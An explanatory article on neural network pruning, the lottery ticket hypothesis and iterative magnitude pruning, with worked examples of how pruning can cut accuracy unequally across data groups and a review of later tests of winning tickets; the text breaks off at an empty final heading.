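# Lottery-ticket subnetworks and unequal accuracy loss across data groups

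## Pruning, capacity and the measurement of unequal loss

A neural network computes an output from an input using adjustable values called weights, of which a large network can have billions. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, or deletes whole parts of the network, to obtain a smaller network that does the same job. Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s, and they usually judge the result by average accuracy on a test set of examples the network did not see in training. A pruned network can keep that average and still do worse on rare classes, unusual examples or minority groups, and how much worse depends partly on how one measures it.

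### What pruning removes

Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, write a network as f(x; W), where x is the input and W is the list of weights. Pruning turns this into f(x; M ⊙ W′). The mask M is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists position by position, so a zero in the mask removes the weight in that position. W′ replaces W because further training may change the surviving weights. For example, if a network has the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.01, the mask 1, 0, 1, 0 leaves 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0. Half the weights are removed, so the sparsity is 50%. The original network, with all its weights, is called the dense network.

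That mask removed the two weights closest to zero, which is magnitude pruning, a common baseline. Magnitude pruning can rank weights within each layer (layer-wise) or across the whole network (global). Most pruning methods train the dense network, score the weights, delete the lowest scorers, and train a little more to recover accuracy (fine-tuning), often repeating the pruning and fine-tuning several times. Iterative magnitude pruning, the procedure behind the lottery ticket hypothesis, differs by resetting the surviving weights to earlier values between rounds.

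Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights wherever they are in the network. Each layer keeps its shape, with zeros scattered through it. Ordinary hardware takes about as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so a network at 90% sparsity may run no faster. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or layers, which leaves a smaller dense network that runs faster on ordinary hardware, but this coarser method usually loses more accuracy. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that keeps two of every four consecutive weights, and some recent graphics chips have circuits for it.

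Unlike pruning, quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. A billion weights take up two gigabytes at 16 bits each and half a gigabyte at 4 bits. Many studies test pruning and quantization side by side, but a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other, because pruning deletes connections while quantization rounds their weights.

Engineers compress networks to save memory, computing time and energy, especially on phones and other small devices. These aims can conflict because every weight takes the same amount of storage, but a filter applied across a large image takes more computation than one applied across a small image. When Blalock and colleagues pruned an image classifier, global ranking gave higher accuracy than layer-wise ranking for a given number of weights, but lower accuracy for a given theoretical speed.

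Pruning also reduces capacity, informally the number of distinct patterns a network can fit. The number of remaining weights is only a rough proxy for capacity. Blalock and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers enlarged a network, pruned it back to its original number of weights, and got fewer errors than with the original. Light pruning sometimes raises accuracy. So a network with a tenth of its weights has not lost nine tenths of its capacity. But at some sparsity, a pruned network can no longer fit everything the dense network fitted.

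### Why the average is not enough

Pruning can preserve average accuracy, and this is about as well established as anything in this literature. It is easy to make the stronger assumption that a pruned model with the same average test accuracy also behaves the same way. The assumption persists with language models. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often validate compressed models by average accuracy and by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sample of real text is under the model.

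An invented example shows why the step fails. A test set has 1,000 images, 950 from group A and 50 from group B, and the dense network gets 90% of each group right. After pruning, it gets ten more images wrong. Average accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, which most engineers would accept. If the ten images all belong to group B, though, that group has gone from 45 correct out of 50 to 35, a drop of twenty points. In general

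overall loss = 0.95 × (loss in A) + 0.05 × (loss in B),

so a point of overall loss can be as much as twenty points in B even if A gains nothing. If A does gain, the average can stay perfectly still. Ten newly correct images in A, about one point for that group, would cancel the whole of B's loss.

This arithmetic proves only that such a thing can happen. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) reported in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that it does. In their experiments, networks with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but diverged sharply on a small subset of images, which the researchers named pruning identified exemplars.

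### Classes, groups and single examples

Group B could be a class, a demographic group or a single example. In a network that predicts hair colour from photographs of faces, "blond" is a class because it is one of the answers the network can give. "Men over forty" is a demographic group, defined by a property of the people in the photographs rather than by the answer. A single example is one photograph. Research on compression has switched between these units. According to *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024), earlier work on images looked first at classes and later at attributes such as gender and age.

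Measuring errors by one attribute at a time can also underestimate the problem for people in overlapping groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), a guide to reporting performance group by group, gives the example of three commercial gender classifiers that made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall.

Pruning can have effects within a group that the group's overall accuracy doesn't show. Paganini (2020), in *Prune Responsibly*, pruned a network that reads handwritten digits and found that three groups of writers lost similar amounts of accuracy, but a few individual writers lost far more than their group. Pruning can also change many individual answers without lowering any group's accuracy.

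A compressed model's accuracy can stay the same, or nearly the same, while many of its answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports compressed language models whose accuracy is within two points of the original even though 5% or more of their answers have changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 cases in which a quantized model and its original had answered the same questions. The median share of questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right was 12%, while the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 cases the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. These results do not demonstrate a disparity, because the changes may be spread evenly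 across groups.

### Rare, hard and mislabelled data

Single examples raise a further problem because "hard" can mean several things. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, found that researchers use the word inconsistently even when their methods are closely related, and proposed three categories of hardness.

A mislabelled example has an ordinary input and a wrong label, such as a car marked as a truck. Mislabelling changes the relation between input and label but not the distribution of inputs. An outlier comes from outside the distribution that produced the rest of the data, so it has probability zero under that distribution. A pixelated image is an outlier close to the original distribution, while a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits is far from it. An atypical example, such as a familiar object seen from an odd angle, is valid but rare, so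 its probability is small but above zero.

Whether a loss of accuracy is harmful depends on the category of example. If a pruned network stops reproducing a wrong label, its measured accuracy falls, but the loss does no harm. A loss on atypical examples is harmful because these are real cases that will occur again in use. Seedat and colleagues advise developers to consider filtering out likely errors but to keep atypical examples, and perhaps to collect more of them.

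Rarity and difficulty are also separate properties of whole classes. Zebras may be rare in a collection of animal photographs but easy to recognise, while wolves and huskies may be common but hard to tell apart. Comparing one large class with one small class cannot show which property caused the accuracy loss. Paganini entered each class's share of the training data and the visual complexity of its images as separate variables to address this.

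### Gaps, ratios and change from the dense model

Studies commonly use four measures. The absolute gap is one group's rate minus another's, in percentage points. The ratio is one group's rate divided by another's. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group. The change from the dense model compares each group's results before and after pruning. The figures below are invented and describe a majority group with 95% of the data and a minority group with 5%.

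| | Dense network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy (error) | 98% (2%) | 94% (6%) |
| Minority accuracy (error) | 92% (8%) | 85% (15%) |
| Average accuracy | 97.7% | 93.55% |
| Absolute gap | 6 points | 9 points |
| Error ratio, minority to majority | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy ratio, minority to majority | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 92% | 85% |

The gap has grown by half because the minority's error rate rose by seven points and the majority's by four. The error ratio has fallen from 4 to 2.5 because the majority's error rate tripled, while the minority's nearly doubled.

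Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, worked out when this happens. Let p be the higher rate and q the lower, and let both rise, by δp and δq. The gap grows while the ratio falls whenever

0 < δp − δq < (p − q) × δq / q.

In the table, the gap grew by 3 points and the right-hand side is 6 × 4 / 2 = 12 points. The ratio would have risen only if the minority's error rate had passed 24%. When rates fall, the gap can shrink while the ratio rises, as happened with infant mortality in the United States. Between 1950 and 1988, the gap between Black and white infant mortality shrank from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, yet the Black rate went from 64% above the white rate to 107% above it.

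Even the two ratios in the table give opposite results, because the groups have moved closer together by the ratio of error rates but further apart by the ratio of accuracies. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* favours error rates, partly because readers hardly notice differences between numbers close to 100. For example, a fall in accuracy from 99% to 98% looks trivial but doubles the number of errors.

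If pruning removes enough weights, the network will do little better than guessing for every group. The gap between groups then tends to close and the ratio tends to approach one, so a useless network can look perfectly fair on both measures. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem because it falls as the network gets worse, but it measures only one group, which may not be the same group before and after pruning.

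*Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) argues for measuring the change from the dense model, because the dense network may already treat groups unequally and pruning should be judged only on the inequality it adds. The paper defines a group's accuracy gap as its accuracy in the dense network minus its accuracy in the pruned one, and its excess accuracy gap as that figure minus the accuracy lost over the whole dataset. In the table, the minority lost 7 points and the dataset 4.15, so the minority's excess is 2.85 points. The paper's summary measure is the largest difference in accuracy loss between any two groups, here 3 points.

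This measure is suited to showing what pruning did. It is less useful for deciding whether to deploy the model, because a minority user gets 85% accuracy regardless of what the accuracy was before pruning. A group that starts with low accuracy also has less to lose, so Wu and colleagues divide each group's accuracy after compression by its accuracy before. By this ratio, their compressed language models lost more accuracy on well-known facts than on obscure ones, even though they remained most accurate on the well-known facts.

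Estimates for small groups are noisy under any measure. In a group with 50 test images, two fewer correct answers lower accuracy by four points, which could easily be chance. Singh calculates how many test items are needed to show that a compressed model is within two points of its original. At the median rate of changed answers, 12%, the number is 1,855, assuming no true difference between the models. If the same rate held within a group that makes up 5% of the data, a test set drawn in natural proportions would need about 37,000 items to include that many of its members.

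### What pruning papers report

Most pruning research has not measured accuracy loss separately for different data groups. Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 papers, 79 of them published since 2010, and found that nearly all measured quality as the change in Top-1 or Top-5 accuracy on image classification. (Top-1 counts only the network's first guess, while Top-5 accepts the right answer among its first five.) Even average accuracy was hard to compare across methods. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and architecture, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other pruning method. Some authors used "percent pruned" to mean the weights removed, and others used it to mean the weights remaining.

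The audited papers almost never reported measures of spread, although results can vary widely by chance. In the audit's own experiments, one method at one level of compression gave 88% accuracy with one random seed and 61% with another. The audit's closing recommendations include testing at least five levels of compression per method and reporting means with standard deviations, but they do not include reporting accuracy by class or group.

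Paganini wrote in the same year that researchers introducing a new pruning method seldom tested it for fairness. The gap extended beyond pruning. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) reviewed 200 papers from leading vision and language conferences, 195 of which evaluated a model. Only 26 gave error bars of any kind, few broke down their results, and none analyzed fairness. *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models* (2024) still listed the lack of common standards as a problem four years after the first audit.

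The newest audit, by Singh, covers claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original. It concerns quantization more than pruning and does not examine group reporting. Of 17 such claims in method papers, model cards and vendors' documents, 16 met Singh's preregistered inclusion rule. Ten of the 16 relied on words such as "negligible" without a number, and none stated beforehand how large a difference would count as negligible. Singh does not call any claim false, and of the 11 with enough detail to check, ten were based on a test set large enough for a two-point margin. But none of the 16 sources released item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so even an outside reader who has group labels for the test items cannot work out which groups lost accuracy without rerunning the models.

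## How iterative magnitude pruning finds winning tickets

Most pruning starts from a trained network, so it saves no computation during training. Researchers had tried to train only the smaller, pruned network from the start, but with fresh random weights it usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that the fresh weights were the problem, and that a small network can learn as well as the large one if it starts from the right values.

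### The hypothesis in words and symbols

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a dense network with random initial weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can be trained alone, from those same initial weights, to at least the dense network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its connections happened to receive initial weights that make training work well.

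In symbols, let W₀ be the initial weights and m the mask. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. The dense network f(x; W₀) reaches its lowest loss on a validation set (examples held back from training) at step j, and its test accuracy at that step is a. The subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ W₀) trains on the same data with the mask fixed, and reaches its own lowest validation loss at step j′ with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask m exists for which

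a′ ≥ a, j′ ≤ j and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |W₀|.

These are the conditions on accuracy, training time and size. ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask, which equals the number of weights left, and |W₀| is the number of weights in the dense network. ≪ means "much smaller than", with no fixed threshold.

The hypothesis does not include a method for finding the mask m, and there are too many possible masks to try them all. A network with ten weights has 1,024 possible masks. The smallest network in Frankle and Carbin's experiments has about 266,000 weights, so the number of possible masks has about 80,000 digits.

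### The procedure

Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) trains the whole network to find out which weights matter, and then goes back to the start:

1. Draw random initial weights W₀, save a copy, and set every entry of the mask to 1.
2. Train the network to the end, holding masked weights at zero.
3. Rank the surviving weights by absolute value and change the mask to 0 for the smallest 20%.
4. Reset the other surviving weights to their saved values in W₀.
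5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough, then train it once more and measure its accuracy.

Unlike pruning with fine-tuning, IMP uses the trained values only for the ranking, then discards them. Many later researchers reset to values from an early training step instead, which is called rewinding. Frankle and Carbin also tried keeping the trained weights between rounds and resetting only at the end, but resetting in every round preserved accuracy and learning speed down to smaller network sizes.

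If each round removes a share p of the surviving weights, then (1 − p)ⁿ of the original weights remain after n rounds. With p = 0.2:

| Rounds | Weights remaining | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% |

This is why papers on lottery tickets are full of odd figures such as 51.2% and 10.7%. The cuts also shrink in absolute terms. Starting from a million weights, the first round removes 200,000, the tenth about 27,000 and the twentieth about 2,900. To end with a chosen share r after n rounds, each round has to keep r^(1/n) of the weights, so reaching 10% in five rounds means keeping 63% each time. (Frankle and Carbin print a different formula for this, which does not give the intended total.)

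### One round on ten weights

The numbers below are invented. The network has ten weights, so a 20% cut removes two of them.

| Weight | Initial value | Value after training | Mask | Value at start of round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.47 | 1 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0 | removed |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.27 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.18 |
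| 7 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | removed |
| 8 | 0.22 | −0.55 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 9 | −0.38 | −0.71 | 1 | −0.38 |
| 10 | 0.09 | −0.15 | 1 | 0.09 |

After training, weights 7 and 3 are closest to zero, at 0.03 and 0.08, so pruning removes them. Weight 3 had the largest initial value, but training shrank it. Weight 4 started at only 0.05 but is kept because training raised it to 0.62. It is reset to 0.05 before round 2.

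In round 2 the eight remaining weights train again from their initial values. They will probably reach different final values this time, because weights 3 and 7 are gone. Their ranking can therefore change. Weight 10 would have been the next one removed after round 1, but it may grow in round 2 without weight 3.

Pruning by initial size would have removed weights 7 and 4 here without training the network first. Frankle and Carbin tried this on their smallest network, and it did even worse than IMP masks with new random weights. In most layers, the surviving weights tended to have started out larger than average, but initial size is a poor substitute for size after training. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026), a study of small networks whose internal codes are easy to read, suggests a possible reason. By the end of dense training,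 ranking the weights by size already reveals much of the structure the network has learned.

An alternative, one-shot pruning, removes all the unwanted weights after a single training run. Morcos, Yu and colleagues (2019) warn in *One ticket to win them all* that one large cut often removes important weights. Smaller cuts make it possible to see which weights the network needs once others have gone. In Frankle and Carbin's tests, cuts of 10% or 20% per round preserved accuracy in clearly smaller networks than cuts of 40% or more. They settled on 20% because it needed fewer rounds than 10% and did nearly as well.

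### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Frankle and Carbin used two standard image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. For MNIST they used LeNet-300-100, a network with two hidden layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. For CIFAR-10 they used three small convolutional networks with two, four and six convolutional layers, which slide filters across the image.

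They measured learning speed by the step at which validation loss was lowest. The figures below are averages of five trials, with the percentage of weights remaining in brackets.

| Network | Weights | Fastest learning | Largest gain in test accuracy | No worse than dense down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 266,000 | 1.6 times faster (21%) | 0.3 points (13.5%) | 3.6% |
| Conv-2 (CIFAR-10) | 4.3 million | 3.5 times faster (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) | about 2% |
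| Conv-4 (CIFAR-10) | 2.4 million | 3.5 times faster (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) | about 2% |
| Conv-6 (CIFAR-10) | 1.7 million | 2.5 times faster (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) | about 2% |

The tickets did better than the hypothesis requires. As pruning went on, the networks at first learned faster and became more accurate, then learned more slowly and lost accuracy. Frankle and Carbin suggest that the dense network is too complex and perhaps overfits (learns accidental details of the training images), while the smallest subnetworks are too simple. The tickets still did better on test images at the end of training, when both they and the dense networks got practically every training image right, so the gains in accuracy were not just a result of stopping early.

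One-shot pruning also produced winning tickets on LeNet, which were more accurate than the dense network with 95% to about 5% of the weights remaining. IMP's tickets learned faster and were more accurate at small sizes, which is why Frankle and Carbin used IMP despite the repeated training.

### New weights and random masks

A ticket consists of a mask and a set of initial weights, and either might explain its success. Frankle and Carbin ran two controls to separate their effects. In random reinitialisation, they kept the ticket's mask but drew new random initial weights. In random pruning, they removed the same number of weights, chosen at random.

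On LeNet with 21% of the weights left, the winning ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times faster than the same mask with reinitialised weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate. The reinitialised networks were already less accurate than the dense network at that size, while the tickets did not fall below it until 2.9% of the weights were left.

On LeNet, reinitialised tickets beat randomly pruned networks, so the mask alone helped. On the convolutional networks, the two controls did not differ significantly. Frankle and Carbin guess that because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, a mask that cuts connections to the blank edges helps whatever the weights are. A convolutional filter passes over the whole image, so it has no connections tied to the edges.

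*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) later repeated both controls at high sparsity, on LeNet and two deeper networks. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for subnetworks reset to the start of training. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, matters a great deal.

| Network and learning rate | Weights left | Dense | IMP | New weights | Random mask |
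|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20, low (0.01) | 8.6% | 88.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 | 85.7 |
| ResNet-20, warmup to 0.03 | 8.6% | 89.7 | 89.6 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| ResNet-20, standard (0.1) | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16, low (0.01) | 5.5% | 91.7 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| VGG-16, warmup to 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| VGG-16, standard (0.1) | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

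In the rows where IMP works, its subnetworks beat both controls by 0.7 to more than four points. The initial weights clearly matter in those cases, but what makes them special is less clear. Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in LeNet's winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, so they did not start close to their final values. Their overall distribution doesn't explain the advantage either, since new weights drawn from the tickets' own initial values did little better than ordinary random ones. The exact values don't seem critical. Adding random noise half as large as the normal spread of the initial weights hardly changed a ticket's accuracy, and tickets with noise three times that spread still beat complete reinitialisation.

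*Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain et al., 2025) offers an explanation for why a mask fails with new weights. If two units in a hidden layer swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes the same function. Two networks trained from different random weights may therefore learn similar units in different positions. A mask made for one network then cuts connections that the other needs.

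To test this, Adnan and colleagues trained two dense networks and matched units that responded similarly to the training images. They then reordered the first network's IMP mask to fit the second, and trained the second network with it. The second network reached higher accuracy with the reordered mask than with the original, and the advantage grew with sparsity. This supports the idea that a ticket's weights are good only in combination with a mask that fits them. Suitable starting values are still necessary, because the reordered mask performed poorly with random initial weights and did well only with weights from shortly after training began.

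### The learning-rate problem

Frankle and Carbin had already struggled with deeper networks in 2018. They tested VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, and a 20-layer residual network, which has 271,000 weights and extra connections that skip over layers. (They called the residual network ResNet-18, but Frankle and colleagues later corrected the name to ResNet-20.) Layer-wise pruning, which removes the same percentage of weights from each layer, suited VGG-19 poorly. Its first convolutional layer has only 1,728 weights and its last has 2.35 million, so the small layers soon become bottlenecks. Frankle and Carbin therefore ranked weights across the whole network, and the smallest VGG-19 ticket shrank from 6.9% of the weights to 1.5%.

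At the usual learning rate of 0.1, IMP found no winning tickets in VGG-19 or the residual network, and its subnetworks did no better than the same masks with new initial weights. Lowering the rate to 0.01 partly restored the earlier pattern. VGG-19 subnetworks stayed within one percentage point of the dense network's accuracy with as little as 3.5% of the weights, though Frankle and Carbin rightly did not count these subnetworks as winning tickets. The residual network's tickets reached 89.5% accuracy, but a dense network trained at 0.1 reached 90.5%.

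The remedy was warmup, which means raising the learning rate gradually from zero. With a warmup of 10,000 steps, IMP found winning tickets in VGG-19 at the full rate of 0.1. For the residual network, warmup allowed a rate of 0.03, and tickets with 27% of the weights then matched the 90.5% accuracy. Frankle and Carbin never found settings that worked for that network at 0.1.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) were more sceptical in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They used one-shot pruning to remove 95% of the weights from a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the pruned network reached 92.6% accuracy with its original initial weights and 91.8% with new random ones. At 0.1, it reached 93.2% and 93.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The original initial weights helped only at the lower learning rate, which made every version of the network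 less accurate.

The two groups disagree less than it seems. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that VGG-19 can still match the dense network after pruning up to 80% of its weights and retraining from new random values. They argue that initial weights matter when further pruning leaves little spare capacity, and their warmup results on VGG-19 support this. But a ticket only has to match a dense network trained with the same settings. The low learning rate reduced the dense ResNet-20's accuracy by almost three points, so the tickets in that row of the table had a lower accuracy to match.

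### Cost, and what the finding is good for

Ten rounds of IMP take ten complete training runs, plus an eleventh to train the ticket. On ordinary hardware, training a pruned network takes nearly as much compute as training the dense one, because the hardware still multiplies by the scattered zeros. Even if compute fell in proportion to the number of weights, the eleven runs would take 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰, or about 4.6, times as much compute as training the dense network once.

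Frankle and Carbin had to train each network 15 to 30 times in a row. They shortened the training schedule of their residual network to make this practical, and did not attempt ImageNet, a much larger image collection. In *Rare Gems*, Sreenivasan, Sohn and colleagues (2022) report that finding a ResNet-20 subnetwork with 1.4% of the weights this way takes 2,850 epochs, or passes through the training data, in nineteen rounds of 150. Their own method, which learns the mask directly while the random weights stay fixed, needs 150 epochs in total.

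Methods that need less training now nearly match the accuracy of iterative magnitude pruning (IMP). *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) compared methods on ResNet-20 at about the same sparsity. IMP with rewinding reached 80.9% accuracy in 3,058 epochs, while the paper's mask search reached 80.3% in 320 epochs.

Some comparisons with IMP are less reliable. Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026) prune gradually during a single training run in *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*. They report 95.1% accuracy on ResNet-18, against 90.5% for lottery tickets. But the 90.5% comes from a 20-layer network that Frankle and Carbin mislabelled as ResNet-18. The 4.6-point difference is therefore between two architectures and is little evidence about the pruning methods.

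Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026), in *One Loop, Two Gains*, observe that IMP has largely been limited to analysis because it requires so much computation. They propose using it where a network has to be retrained repeatedly anyway, for example each time experts label a new batch of data. For most other purposes, an engineer who only wants a small network can prune a trained one and fine-tune it without resetting the weights to their initial values.

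The result is more important for understanding training. Researchers already knew that a small network could *represent* what a large one had learned. Frankle and Carbin showed that a small network could also *learn* it, at least on these image tasks, so most of the dense network's weights are not needed for the learning itself, though they may still be needed to find the right subnetwork. Frankle and Carbin conjecture, but did not test, that training a dense network amounts to picking out and training a well-initialised subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022) similarly think that IMP takes too much computation to be useful for speeding up training, but that it gives an idea of how few weights a network needs to train successfully.

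### What "matching" leaves open

The accuracy condition, a′ ≥ a, is applied less strictly in practice. Frankle and colleagues call a subnetwork "matching" if its accuracy is less than 0.2 points below the dense network's, to allow for noise. The LeNet subnetwork in the table above qualifies under this rule, with 98.2% accuracy against the dense network's 98.3%. Tscheschner and colleagues do not fix the margin, and define the winning ticket as the sparsest candidate that stays within it.

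Whatever the margin, a and a′ are averages over the whole test set. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes. Suppose a ticket gets 90 more cat images wrong than the dense network does, and ten more images right in each of the other nine classes. Its accuracy on cats is nine points lower, but its overall accuracy is the same, so it is still a winning ticket if it is small and trains fast enough.

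The 0.2-point margin permits up to 19 further errors on 10,000 test images without any gains to offset them. Spread across the whole test set, these errors are negligible, but if they all fell in one group of 100 images, that group's accuracy would drop by 19 points.

A stricter definition would require a′(g) ≥ a(g) for every group g, where a(g) is the dense network's accuracy on that group and a′(g) is the ticket's. Any ticket that met this condition would also at least match the dense network's average accuracy, but a ticket can match the average and still be less accurate on some groups. The conditions on training time and size do not prevent this, because both describe the network as a whole.

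Frankle and Carbin's tickets fitted almost the whole training set even with about 2% of the weights, so they still had room for unusual training images. But fitting an unusual training image does not guarantee the right answer on a similar test image. These experiments also could not have shown what happens to a rare class, even with results broken down by class, because every class in CIFAR-10 is the same size.

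## Later tests of the lottery ticket hypothesis

Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) did not find winning tickets in deeper networks at standard learning rates. Frankle and colleagues saw the same failure on ImageNet with ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million weights. They pruned the network in one step to save computation, kept 30% of the weights, and reset those to their initial values. The resulting subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 percentage points below the dense network. The same subnetwork with new random weights reached 73.4%, and a randomly pruned one reached 73.1%. Researchers have since made IMP work on larger networks, but their explanations of why it works have weakened the original hypothesis.

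### The straight-line test

Frankle and colleagues linked the failure to randomness in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, uses small batches of examples in random order, often with random changes such as flipping an image. Two copies of a network can therefore start with the same weights and end with different ones.

To measure how much this matters, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies with different random orders, which gave final weights W₁ and W₂. They then tested networks along the straight line between the two:

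W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two copies. If E is the share of test images a network gets wrong, the instability is

max over α of E(W(α)) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)].

For example, if both copies get 8% of images wrong and the worst network on the straight line between their weights gets 9% wrong, the instability is one percentage point. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if its instability was below two points. Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if error does not rise substantially along the line between them.

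Of the dense networks tested, only LeNet was stable at the start of training. For the others, error along the line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. But when the copies split after some shared training, every network became stable fairly early.

| Network | Dense network stable from | IMP subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
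| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

These results suggested rewinding to an early training step k instead of step 0. Once k was late enough for the subnetwork to be stable, it also matched the dense network's accuracy. Where IMP had worked from step 0, as on LeNet or with a low learning rate, the subnetworks were already stable at that step. On every network except LeNet, subnetworks with random masks stayed unstable and less accurate at all the rewinding points tested, so the choice of mask matters too.

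Stability and accuracy were closely correlated over a range of sparsities. In ResNet-20, subnetworks became stable and accurate at about the same step when between 51.2% and 13.4% of the weights remained. With more than 80% remaining, even random masks matched the dense network, and with less than 13.4%, IMP failed at every rewinding point.

Rewinding changes the hypothesis because the subnetwork no longer starts from random weights. If it is rewound to step 500, its weights have already had some training as part of the dense network. Frankle and colleagues therefore call it a matching subnetwork rather than a winning ticket, but many later papers use "ticket" for both.

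### Tickets return to the dense network's solution

Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, made training more stable by using larger batches, which average out more of the randomness, instead of rewinding. Resetting ResNet-20 to its initial weights gave no advantage over new random weights with the usual batch of 128 images, but IMP found winning tickets from the initial weights with batches well above 512. IMP's failure to find a winning ticket therefore does not prove that none exists.

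The paper extends this conclusion to large networks, but its evidence comes mainly from small ones. The same experiment on ImageNet would have taken more than 350 days on the researchers' hardware, so they tested only a lower learning rate for ResNet-50. The subnetwork's shortfall shrank from 2.4 to 2.0 points, while the dense network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.1%.

There is better support for the explanation that Evci and colleagues proposed in 2020, that tickets retrain to roughly the solution the network had reached before pruning. Maene and colleagues measured the angle between the final weights of different pruning rounds, which would be close to 90 degrees if the weights were unrelated. The rounds were nearly perpendicular to each other when trained with small batches, but the angles were very small with large batches, which indicates that those tickets were returning to roughly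 the same solution.

To test whether this return causes the tickets' success, Maene and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = (λ / n) × Σ cos²(angle between the current weights and earlier solution i),

where n is the number of earlier solutions and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero when the current weights are perpendicular to all earlier solutions. With it, IMP no longer found tickets, and accuracy fell to about the level of randomly reinitialised networks. The penalty had no noticeable effect on the reinitialised networks themselves, so it did not simply make training harder. Reversing its sign, which pulls the weights towards earlier solutions, produced tickets even with small batches, although they were less accurate than rewound subnetworks.

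This implies that much of a ticket's information comes from training the dense network. Dense training determines which weights grow large, the mask records which ones, and the initial weights lead training back to a similar solution. A ticket found by IMP is therefore poor evidence that anyone could have identified it before training. Maene and colleagues limit this conclusion to IMP, since other search methods might find different kinds of tickets.

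A mask can hold a lot of information by itself. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found masks that gave untrained random networks 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives about 10%. They also found that reinitialised tickets can train well if the new weights keep the positive or negative signs of the original weights.

### What the mask encodes

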